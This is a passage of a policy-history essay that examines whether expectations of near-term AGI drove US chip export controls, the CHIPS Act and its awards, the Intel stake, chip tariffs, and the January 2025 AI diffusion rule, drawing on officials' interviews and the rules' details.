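By October 2022, the United States had been restricting chips for Chinese military computing for more than seven years. In February 2015, under President Obama, the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centers on the Entity List, a list of organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The university had used American processors to build two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, and Commerce believed China used the machines for work on nuclear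 explosives. The decision kept Intel from supplying chips for an upgrade.

The Trump administration listed five more organizations in June 2019 because of their work on faster supercomputers and their military ties. The Biden administration added seven in April 2021, including the chip designer Phytium. In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the computing facilities at such organizations as useful for designing hypersonic missiles, space planes and stealth technology. The rule tightened restrictions on 28 organizations, including all 16 of these.

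Trump's first administration also supplied much of the method. It put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Late that year it added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to the list. It also worked to keep China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In The Wire China's interview *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan credited his predecessors with pioneering such "choke point" restrictions and said the Biden team took them forward. Robert Shaw, an export control specialist, told Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) that policy toward China had followed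 "a similar vector" since Obama.

This history is good evidence that military competition could have produced a strict rule in 2022. Both parties in Congress also welcomed the controls, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

The precedents explain the rule's breadth less well. Nearly all earlier chip restrictions targeted a named organization, whereas the October rule covered a whole class of chips for all of China. BIS said it made the change because civilian and military buyers were hard to tell apart, and Chinese companies' history of diverting chips to military projects supports that explanation. But this problem was not new in 2022, and it doesn't explain why BIS based the chip limits on fast links and low-precision arithmetic, which matter so much for training AI. Some officials must have concluded that AI training was worth blocking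 in its own right.

### What Sullivan said in 2022 and afterwards

The clearest public statement of the policy's aim came three weeks before the rule, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because they were so basic to other technologies.

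Belief in near-term AGI would explain the new goal, since a country that expects a decisive breakthrough should want the biggest possible lead when it happens. The rest of the speech suggests a more general concern with technology. Sullivan said that computing, biotechnology and clean energy would be the most important families of technology in the coming decade. He included AI in computing, along with microelectronics and quantum computing, and linked advances in computing to scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernization. He did not mention AGI. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. If controls could weaken an enemy's forces over time, that was a reason to go beyond the old two-generation margin regardless of how AI developed.

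The Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted Sullivan's speech, is the private successor to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defense. The commission had already recommended in its 2021 final report that the US stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered at the commission's summit, Sullivan (2021) described rivals that used their control of supply chains to coerce others and gained access to sensitive data by exporting their software and networks. These concerns are about economic and political power and do not depend on AGI.

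Sullivan gave AI more prominence when he looked back in 2026. He told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT, "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything", and that computing power was central to progress in it. This may well be true, since he has also recalled that demonstrations of language models made an impression on him early in his time in office, but hindsight may have made the conviction seem stronger than it was. In October 2024, he told the National War College that AI's frontier was advancing faster than that of other technologies (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*), a comparison he did not make in the 2022 speech. In either version, he describes a belief that AI would be transformative and depended on computing power, but he gives no date for the transformation.

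In the summer of 2025, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast on AI, asked Sullivan how soon he expected powerful AI. Sullivan said that its arrival within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility", and that he had taken this seriously as national security adviser. He did not think it was inevitable, or certain to arrive even by 2030, because well-informed people disagreed. He could still have thought it probable, so his answer doesn't quite rule out a belief that AGI was imminent. But he sounds like someone preparing for a possibility, and he is unlikely to have been more confident in 2022, when models were much weaker.

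The AGI planning exercise he began in 2022 is consistent with this attitude, so it is weak evidence of when he expected AGI. It would be stronger evidence if the people drafting the chip rule had changed a threshold or a deadline because of its conclusions.

He said the "original impetus" for the controls was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use to gain a national security advantage. That could mean chips for a weapons system or for building what he called "super powerful AI". This motive is broad enough to include AGI but doesn't depend on it.

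### The officials who believed in computing power

Sullivan approved the policy, but more specialized staff developed it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group (Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself) arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced of the importance of computing power. They spent that year and the next putting the controls in place. Buchanan says Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while most of the government was occupied with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

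Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan had all worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before 2021. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET in 2019, also later joined the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded research on catastrophic risks from AI, provided CSET's founding grant. The grant makes it more likely that the group had encountered serious arguments about AGI, but people who share a funder can still disagree about how soon AGI will come.

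Their writing from the time is better evidence. Buchanan argued in a summer 2020 Foreign Affairs essay that American AI policy should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. Khan wrote CSET papers on AI chips and their supply chain. Buchanan recalls that many members of the group had worked out the theory behind the controls in 2019 and 2020. The policy they later pursued closely matches these views, which is strong evidence that their belief in compute scaling mattered. A president who only wanted to look tough on China could have added more companies to the Entity List, as his predecessor had, without restricting chips based on how fast they exchange data.

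Their superiors' wishes still mattered. Sullivan came into office convinced that the United States and China were in intense competition, and he and Kurt Campbell had written in 2019 that the era of engagement was over. He had also created a new office for technology and national security on the National Security Council. Most plausibly, the administration already wanted to compete over technology, and this group persuaded it that computing power was the best place to do so.

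Buchanan insists that the controls could be justified without assuming AGI, but his own conviction came from the scaling laws and GPT-3. The case the group made to others was about nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He says that everything in that case was true, and there is no reason to doubt him. Even if it was also enough to persuade others, it may not have been what motivated him.

So the officials closest to the rule probably had a motive beyond military modeling, which Buchanan describes as the prospect of increasingly powerful AI. Some of them probably expected AGI soon, since anyone who took the scaling laws seriously in 2020 was likely to have thought about where they led. In August 2025, WIRED reconstructed the decision, drawing on more than ten former officials and experts, and found that some had AGI in mind while others did not. If people who disagreed about AGI could support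 the same rule, their shared belief in the importance of computing power explains their agreement better than a belief that only some of them held.

Miller's account of the controls is about the same shared belief. Buchanan's remarks to Ezra Klein come closer to expressing a belief that AGI is imminent, but he made them in 2025, after watching two years of rapid AI progress from the White House.

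### Whether the rule needed a belief in near-term AGI

How officials limited the controls suggests that they were preparing for a long competition. In a second interview, ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan listed the constraints they faced. Before acting, officials considered how China might retaliate. They wanted to avoid restricting ordinary commercial chips, and they needed support from allies, American companies and a government whose members had "very different views". He called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and defended it as more sustainable over the long term than a blanket ban.

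A government that expected AGI by 2027 would have had less reason to worry about sustaining its policy, and might have accepted a serious fight with Beijing to get a tighter blockade. The handling of chipmaking equipment also suggests that the Biden team was not acting on that expectation. It could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling the equipment to China, but it negotiated with their governments instead. Sullivan says there was no great internal fight over this, and he still thinks that coercing allies has real long-term drawbacks. China kept buying equipment, and the interviewer told both Sullivan and Buchanan that its imports had doubled after the controls began.

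Equipment takes years to turn into a working factory and then into chips, so officials in a hurry would have concentrated on finished chips. Supporters of the AGI explanation can reply that officials did use the Foreign Direct Product Rule for those. But officials also restricted American equipment, and those limits took effect on October 7, two weeks before the limits on finished chips. The equipment limits may have come first only to prevent a last rush of shipments. Still, limits on equipment have most of their effect over a decade, and their prominence is easier to explain if officials expected the competition to last that long.

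White House officials wanted wider limits than the Commerce Department did, and Buchanan says his own view was always "maximalist". This split would be consistent with belief in AI's importance driving support for the controls, but the officials' jobs could also explain it, since Commerce deals with exporters every day and a White House adviser on AI does not. Buchanan likewise says that Sullivan had to balance concerns that a specialist could ignore.

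On present evidence, the belief that AGI was imminent was probably not necessary for the October 2022 rule. Officials who held it may have pushed harder because of it, and even a modest chance of AGI could have strengthened the case for a large lead. But the rule's timing, its restriction to China and its chip thresholds all make sense without it. Without the compute-scaling belief, military competition would probably still have led to new restrictions on Chinese supercomputing centers and chipmakers, and perhaps to limits on advanced equipment, but BIS would have been much less likely to ban a commercial AI chip for every buyer in China.

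Sullivan doubts that strategy has rested on a clear view of AGI. He told ChinaTalk that a world rapidly approaching AGI calls for different policy than a world of slow and uneven progress, and that the government and the AI companies had not properly worked out how confident they were in either scenario. He was describing policy in general, and his complaint extends beyond his time in office. Still, the remark would be odd coming from someone who had built his most important technology policy on a forecast of AGI.

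### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The original rule covered only chips that exceeded the limits on both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia could slow down the links on its best chips, keep almost all their processing power, and go on selling them to China. Sullivan later admitted that the limit on link speed "didn't make sense", and said the administration had to update the controls partly for that reason.

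In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition. Any data center chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a license, and so did less powerful ones that packed enough performance into a small area:

performance density = performance score / chip area in square millimeters

Under this second test, a chip with a score of only 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density reached 5.92. BIS added this test to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips. It also extended the license requirements to more than 40 other countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to obtain chips through intermediaries. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips at high speed, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List.

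These revisions came after ChatGPT, so belief in near-term AGI was more likely to have influenced them. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that language models "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". This is the most direct evidence that progress in AI changed the controls, and Sullivan was the official best placed to know. He described a change in which technologies counted as important for national security, but did not say that officials had revised their estimate of when AGI would arrive. Chatbots that could write code and analyze documents were reason enough for that change.

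Much of the new material also closed gaps in the 2022 rule. The 2023 rule restored a ban that Nvidia had avoided, and officials who had wanted to block the A100 in 2022 needed no new belief to want its replacement blocked. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, he would have used the performance density test in 2022 and restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier. He may have thought of some of these changes only in hindsight. If he wanted them at the time, ChatGPT did not give him his reason, though it may have made other officials more willing to accept stricter controls.

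## The CHIPS Act and the aim of making chips at home

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on August 9, 2022, two months before the October chip controls, and some of the same officials worked on both. The Act aimed to get companies to build chip factories in the United States. Someone could want that without any view on AGI, so the Act is a useful comparison. If belief in near-term AGI also appeared in the work on the Act, it had probably spread well beyond a few White House specialists.

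### From the 2020 bills to the signing

The subsidy program dates from Trump's first term. In May 2020 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona. A Wikipedia article copied on doc.surf traces the CHIPS bill to that deal, which the State Department official Keith Krach and his team had brokered. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the CHIPS for America Act the next month, and Congress soon wrote a version of it into the defense policy law for fiscal 2021. That law authorized the Commerce Department to subsidize chip factories but provided no money.

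Congress had therefore created the program before Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan reached the White House in 2021. They could help get it funded and decide how Commerce would run it, but their belief in computing power can't explain why it existed.

The debate over funding lasted another year and a half. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), members of Congress worried about losing industrial and technological ground to China, about the supply of chips for weapons, and about companies' trouble importing chips during the pandemic. The American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, while much of the new capacity was built in Taiwan and South Korea. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have cut off the supply of the most advanced chips, and carmakers and their suppliers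 had already learned from the pandemic shortage what a cutoff might be like.

The figures on capacity come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, which lobbied for the subsidies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also pressed Congress for the money in November 2021. Chipmakers had leverage because they could hold back their plans. Local media reported in January 2022 that GlobalFoundries was waiting for the act to pass before it submitted plans for a second factory in Malta, New York. But a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of the subsidies in June 2021, when the Senate passed a broader technology bill.

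That broader bill did include AI, authorizing about $100 billion over five years for research, commercialization and training in AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, communications, biotechnology and energy. AI's place in this list suggests that senators saw it as one important technology among several, a much weaker belief than expecting a machine that could do nearly all mental work by 2027.

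### What Congress paid for

Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for fiscal years 2022 to 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act*. The main fund received $50 billion, of which $39 billion was for building and equipping factories and most of the rest for research. The remaining $2.7 billion went to three smaller funds for defense, for workforce and education, and for international technology security. Companies could also claim a tax credit for 25% of their investment in chip factories, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025.

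Congress told the Commerce Department to favor projects that filled gaps in the domestic supply chain "across a diverse range of technology and process nodes". A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes fit more transistors onto a chip, and the best AI chips need nodes at or near the leading edge. Cars and medical devices mostly use older ones. SPIE's *The road ahead for the CHIPS and Science Act* notes that Congress reserved $2 billion of the factory money for older chips and gave priority to critical industries such as carmaking. The pandemic chip shortage explains that reserve much more easily than preparation for AGI does.

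Buchanan's remark that the act is "not an AGI-focused policy at all" fits this history. He told ChinaTalk that a person could reach the same policy "without believing in AGI or even really powerful AI systems". He has little to gain by describing the act a particular way, though he was less closely involved in it than Chhabra and Khan were. His second remark is about what would have been enough to justify the act, so the awards are better evidence of what officials wanted from it.

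### The awards

By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion in direct funding to 19 companies for 40 projects, along with $5.5 billion in loans.

| Type of project | Share of direct funding | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic chips | 59% | $18.1 billion |
| Leading-edge memory chips | 20% | $6.1 billion |
| Current-generation and older chips | 10% | $3.1 billion |
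| Everything else | 11% | $3.4 billion |

The Congressional Research Service gives the first three percentages. The last row is the remainder, which presumably includes packaging plants and suppliers of wafers and other materials.

Almost four-fifths of the money went to leading-edge chipmaking, which is consistent with an AI motive but also with others. AI processors are leading-edge logic chips and need advanced memory, but phones, laptops and ordinary servers use both kinds of chip too. Dependence on Taiwan was also greatest at the leading edge. And because the leading edge is the most expensive part of the industry, a program meant to cover every kind of chip would still spend most of its money there. TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung together received about 84% of the grants and loans.

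An AI chip can't be used until a packaging plant joins its processor to stacks of memory, and few plants can do this to the standard AI chips need. Officials trying to secure a complete American supply of AI chips quickly would have had reason to treat packaging as urgent, but Amkor, which specializes in packaging, received only up to $407 million, slightly over 1% of the total. Other awards may also have paid for packaging, so packaging's true share is probably higher.

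Commerce was also slow. It signed its first preliminary agreement, for $36 million with the defense contractor BAE Systems, in December 2023 and announced the first final award in September 2024, 25 months after Biden signed the act. Part of the delay came from conditions that had little to do with output. Biden had ordered the department to encourage links to underserved regions and to build up regional manufacturing, and 13 of the 19 companies received money set aside for training workers. An administration in a hurry would probably have dropped some of these conditions, though bureaucracies are often slow even when their leaders want to move quickly.

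### Factory dates and AGI dates

If AGI is three years away, a factory that opens in six will probably be too late to help the United States reach it first. Many of the funded factories have timelines that long. The completion dates in the award agreements run from November 2024 to October 2033, and several companies have pushed back their original plans.

| Factory | Final award | Earlier planned start | Later planned start |
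|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first factory, Phoenix | November 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
| TSMC, second factory, Phoenix | November 2024 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Amkor, packaging plant, Peoria, Arizona | December 2024 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | November 2024 | 2026 | 2030 |
| Micron, first factory, Clay, New York | December 2024 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that in late 2024 an official gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and the same chance in each later three-year period if it had not yet come. The probability that a factory opening after t years would open before AGI is then:

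P(t) = 0.5^(t/3)

The probability is 25% for a factory that takes six years, such as Intel's in Ohio, and about 13% for a project that takes nine years, which is close to the last date in the agreements. The official would be spending money now on a factory that would probably open too late for the event he cared about. For someone worried about a blockade of Taiwan, a factory that opens in 2030 protects against a blockade in any later year.

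The argument is weaker for the act itself than for the awards. In August 2022, TSMC's first Arizona factory and a Samsung factory in Texas were both due to begin production in 2024, and Intel's in Ohio within a few years. An official who then expected AGI by 2027 could have thought some factories would open in time. Congress didn't foresee the delays, so they can't be evidence of what it intended. TSMC blamed one delay on a shortage of skilled workers and another on uncertainty about the subsidies, while Intel cited market demand.

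By late 2024 officials knew much more about the delays. ChatGPT had been out for two years, and Sullivan has said that he took seriously the possibility of powerful AI within a couple of years. Commerce still signed agreements with milestones as late as 2033. This is fairly good evidence that near-term AGI did not determine how the department spent the money, but it isn't conclusive, because Congress had appropriated the money for factories and Commerce couldn't have spent it on, for example, a stockpile of AI chips.

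American AI companies could already buy chips made in Taiwan, so moving production to Arizona did not give them more computing power as long as shipments continued. For someone expecting AGI soon, the domestic factories were insurance against losing those shipments, but they would be of little use if they started production in 2030 and the race to AGI ended in 2027. Stockpiling chips would have been the faster way to prepare.

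### The officials who backed both policies

Buchanan gives Chhabra and Khan, who also worked on the October controls, "tremendous credit" for their work on the CHIPS Act. Sullivan also backed both policies. He told ChinaTalk that, unusually for a national security adviser, he advocated and designed domestic industrial policy, including on chips, and that he put much of his effort into this in his first two years.

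Someone who thinks belief in AGI mattered can argue from this that the two policies had a single purpose, with the controls slowing China and the act giving the United States a secure supply of the same chips. A country with AGI would want as many processors as possible to run copies of it, so a factory that opened three years after AGI arrived could still be very valuable. An official who was unsure when AGI would arrive might also sensibly have supported some measures that would take effect quickly and others that would take effect later.

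All of this is possible, and it may describe how Chhabra or Khan saw the act. But the argument makes the belief compatible with almost any chip policy, early or late, so the belief gives no reason to expect a particular one. The belief also explains little here, since Congress had approved the program before these officials arrived and had ample other reasons to fund it.

Chivvis and Hsia (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, which gives a simpler account of what connected export controls and industrial policy. It describes both as parts of one strategy for a long competition with China, in which officials assumed that neither country could defeat the other without unacceptable harm to itself. Officials who expected AGI to give one side a decisive lead within a few years would be unlikely to have planned for indefinite coexistence.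 The interviewees were describing their own record, as Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge, and may have made it sound more coherent than it was.

The overlap in personnel should make historians careful with the other cases. Chhabra and Khan shared a belief about AI and also backed a policy that didn't depend on that belief. So when someone with strong views on AI worked on a rule, their involvement shows little more than that those views could have influenced it. The CHIPS Act has no feature as closely tied to AI training as the October rule's chip thresholds.

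### The government's stake in Intel

In March 2025 Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce debt, and he argued that tariffs would do more to bring factories home. Congress kept the act, so his administration set out to renegotiate the awards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that federal money should make up 4% or less of a project's cost. Micron and TSMC got under that figure by promising to invest more, and Micron's award rose by $275 million.

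In August 2025, Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake in return for $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded it but not yet paid. Of this, $5.7 billion was factory grants under the CHIPS Act, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a Pentagon program to secure advanced chips for national security. Earlier that month, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), internal documents from a shareholder lawsuit show that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

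In public, both sides gave reasons about manufacturing and money, neither of which depends on advanced AI, let alone AGI. Intel (2025) cited American technology and manufacturing leadership and its own role in expanding the domestic chip industry. According to Fortune (2025), Trump said that Intel had suffered from bad management and that he had asked for 10% of the company, worth about $10 billion.

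The terms also fit these reasons. The government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%, and Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage a sale. That protects a domestic manufacturer. However, Intel told regulators that it would no longer have to meet the construction milestones in its original award. Officials who needed American AI chips within a few years would have had strong reason to keep those milestones, and so would officials who mainly wanted factories. Dropping them suggests that the administration cared most about getting a good price.

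The administration has used the same approach where AI is a minor concern. In January 2026 Commerce offered USA Rare Earth $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for stock. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a critical opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, describes the Intel deal as the model for government stakes in dozens of public companies. A motive that applies to all these companies explains the deals better than one that could apply only to Intel.

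### The chip tariffs

AI appears most clearly in the stated reasons for the tariffs. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced computing chips. The White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, relied on Lutnick's finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Most of its reasons could have come from the 2021 debate: missiles, radar, power grids and pacemakers need chips, and a break in foreign supply would harm the economy and the armed forces.

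But Trump also called the taxed chips an important element of his AI policy, and wrote that imports could "accelerate AI innovation in the United States". He exempted chips for American data centers, startups and research, among other uses. Many of the chips still taxed were passing through the country on their way abroad, including H200s sold to China, on which the government takes a 25% charge. He asked for a review of the data center market by July 1, 2026, which could have led him to change the tariff. According to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026), the administration had not published one by late August.

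The exemption for data centers shows that officials were unwilling to make AI more expensive at home to support domestic chipmaking. Someone who expected AGI soon would have wanted this exemption, but so would any company building data centers and any official who saw AI as a growing industry. Trump did not forecast what AI would become, and he exempted consumer and industrial uses on the same terms.

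He also put off deciding on broader chip tariffs. The proclamation describes them as a second phase, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In September 2026 Lutnick was still promising such a tariff, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. When the administration proposed new tariffs on 14 economies that November, it left out chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment, as Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports.

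The case for the November tariffs on South Korea is harder to reconcile with an expectation of AGI. The U.S. Trade Representative's office objected that Korean companies, hoping to profit from demand for AI, were building too many memory factories. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion* quotes the office's warning that "oversupply could arrive as soon as the new capacity comes online". Officials who expected AGI within five years would more likely have worried about a shortage and been glad that an ally was building the factories. But trade officials preparing a case about excess capacity have to argue that there is too much of something, so the warning may not reflect what the White House expects from AI.

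## The January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. Known as the diffusion rule, it also put export controls on some finished AI models. The CHIPS Act and the 2022 controls had dealt with chips and the factories that make them, but this rule also dealt with where companies could train and store the most capable models. If belief in near-term AGI shaped any of the eight policies, the evidence is most likely to be in this rule.

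### How the rule worked

BIS (2025) sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers call tiers. The rule treated buyers according to both their own location and where their ultimate parent company was headquartered, so a Chinese company's German subsidiary counted as Chinese.

| Tier | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Exempt from licensing if the buyer certified how it would use them | Exempt for Tier 1 companies that stored them securely |
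| 2: most of the world | Licenses normally granted up to a cap, then refused | Licenses normally refused to local companies |
| 3: China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others under US arms embargoes | Licenses normally refused | Licenses normally refused |

For the Tier 2 caps, BIS used the performance score from the 2022 rule, added up over all the chips that a country or company received. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* equated the largest cap with 320,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, which implies a score of about 15,800 per chip.

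| Route into a Tier 2 country | Cap on total performance score | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, for a government that gave Washington security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved local data center company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
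| The same, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

Companies that wanted to run large data centers could apply for advance approval. A Tier 1 company could get a single approval for most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 and put no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A Tier 2 company needed separate approval for each country, along with an arrangement between that country's government and the US government.

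The server areas of approved data centers could have no windows and needed either round-the-clock guards or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to check staff for ties to the Chinese government and keep controlled model weights on dedicated machines. If someone could copy a model out through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to limit that connection to a reviewed interface.

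The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took 10^26 operations or more. This was the first export control on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). BIS exempted any model with published weights, and any closed model less capable than the best published one. It also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) called the scope of that claim "breathtaking".

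### The case for a trace of AGI belief

The rule's treatment of training is the best evidence that officials thought the decisive question was who would build the most powerful model. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". An approved company could run a controlled model in a Tier 2 country and sell access to it there. But it needed further permission to train one there, even in its own guarded data center, or to train one anywhere for a Tier 2 customer.

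BIS also wanted Tier 2 companies' largest clusters to stay behind the largest it expected anyone to build. The leaked draft set the gap at "approximately 12 months, or one generation," and Gibson Dunn found the same gap in the published version. Fear of smuggling doesn't fully explain the gap, because these companies would already have passed the security checks. BIS may also have expected a breakthrough soon, which would make a one-year lead especially valuable.

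A rough calculation shows how much the caps could do by themselves. Assume that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of that:

days of training = 10^26 / (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

Training a model that reaches the threshold for controlled weights takes about 58 days with 50,000 chips, a country's whole allocation of licensed sales, and more than four and a half years with 1,700. BIS therefore can't have relied on the caps alone to keep such models out of Tier 2. But the caps would have kept Tier 2 behind a frontier that BIS expected to move quickly. The cap for an approved local company rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS tied that cap to the largest clusters, so BIS presumably expected those clusters to grow at a similar rate.

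That forecast is about computing power, and BIS attached no forecast of AGI to it. BIS treated the computing power used in training as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. At the start of the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS wrote only that performance improvements "may continue" as developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models. The dangers it described there were weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, cyberattacks, military and intelligence uses, and mass surveillance. It took them from assessments that the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security published in early 2024. This reasoning fits the compute-scaling belief without depending on AGI by 2030.

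Two parts of the rule fit the AGI explanation badly. First, companies could publish a model of any capability without a license, which is strange if officials feared AGI reaching Beijing. They may have had little choice, because export law generally doesn't restrict published information. Second, BIS gave data centers until January 15, 2026, to meet the cybersecurity and staff-vetting conditions, though most other requirements took effect on May 15, 2025. A year is a long time to leave weights less protected if AGI may be two or three years away, but data centers need time to meet such standards whatever officials believe about AI.

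How serious the rule's drawbacks look depends heavily on when one expects AGI to arrive. Harithas (2025), in a critique for CSIS, argued that Tier 2 countries would resent being kept a generation behind and dependent on Washington's goodwill, and would try to join Tier 1 or move closer to China. Greg Allen, also at CSIS, acknowledged to TIME that the rule might push buyers toward China. He supported it anyway, because a chipmaker needs five to ten years to turn even huge investments into advanced chips, and China doesn't have that long if AGI is near. This is the clearest example of someone using an AGI forecast to answer the main objection to the rule, but Allen was outside the government, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials thought.

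### Diversion, data centers and the Gulf

The aim of stopping chip diversion to China explains much of the rule, even without a belief in near-term AGI. BIS said that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not buy at home, and TIME described an international smuggling network. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centers, a gap open since 2022. Worldwide licensing, limits per country and semiannual counts of installed chips are sensible responses to these problems.

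This explanation also fits the membership of Tier 2, which included several NATO and European Union members as well as Israel and Singapore. According to Gibson Dunn, American officials thought these governments had not yet adopted strong enough controls on chips and computing power. The explanation fails mainly on the 12-month gap and the ban on frontier training in approved data centers. Fear of theft could account for the ban, since a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights and officials may have trusted only close allies to protect them, but it accounts less well for the gap.

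The wish to keep data centers at home explains the requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a location rule in the export regulations and compared it to the government's efforts to bring chip production home. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that in the same final weeks of his term, Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers. But this economic policy would not require license controls on model weights, and it is hard to reconcile with letting companies place up to half their computing power abroad.

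Tier 2 also included the Gulf states, which had the money to build very large data centers. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that officials were discussing caps on AI chip sales to individual countries, with a focus on the Persian Gulf. Under the rule, a government there could double its country's allocation by giving assurances, and local companies could get far more if their government reached an arrangement with Washington. Approved companies also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Bargaining power explains these terms well. The Trump administration later got concessions without the rule. Its licenses for the United Arab Emirates required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for each dollar spent in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

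Together, these three motives could have produced most of the rule. They don't explain why it deliberately created a gap in capability between vetted companies in different countries. The simplest explanation for that gap is that officials believed more computing power produces more capable AI and wanted the US to stay ahead. Expecting AGI soon would have made that wish more urgent.

### Drafting and the final week

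TIME described the rule as following two events over the Christmas holidays. OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on difficult reasoning tests where no AI system had previously scored above 5%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that outperformed every American open-source language model. TIME wrote that the events "underlined" what some officials had argued for years, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused the rule.

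OpenAI's o3, announced on December 20, 2024, almost certainly did not cause the rule's main features. The rule's BIS docket number begins with 250107, which probably stands for January 7, 2025. Officials could hardly have written a rule of nearly 50,000 words and taken it through several departments in 18 days. BIS had already created the program of approved data centers on October 2, and Bloomberg reported that officials were discussing country caps that month. So the work began by October at the latest.

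The rule's content also shows little sign of influence from either event. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that published its own weights, so controls on closed American weights would not have hindered its success. Tighter limits on smuggling might have, but those follow from the 2023 rules and years of evasion. The two events could still have affected the final decisions, such as whether to publish the rule.

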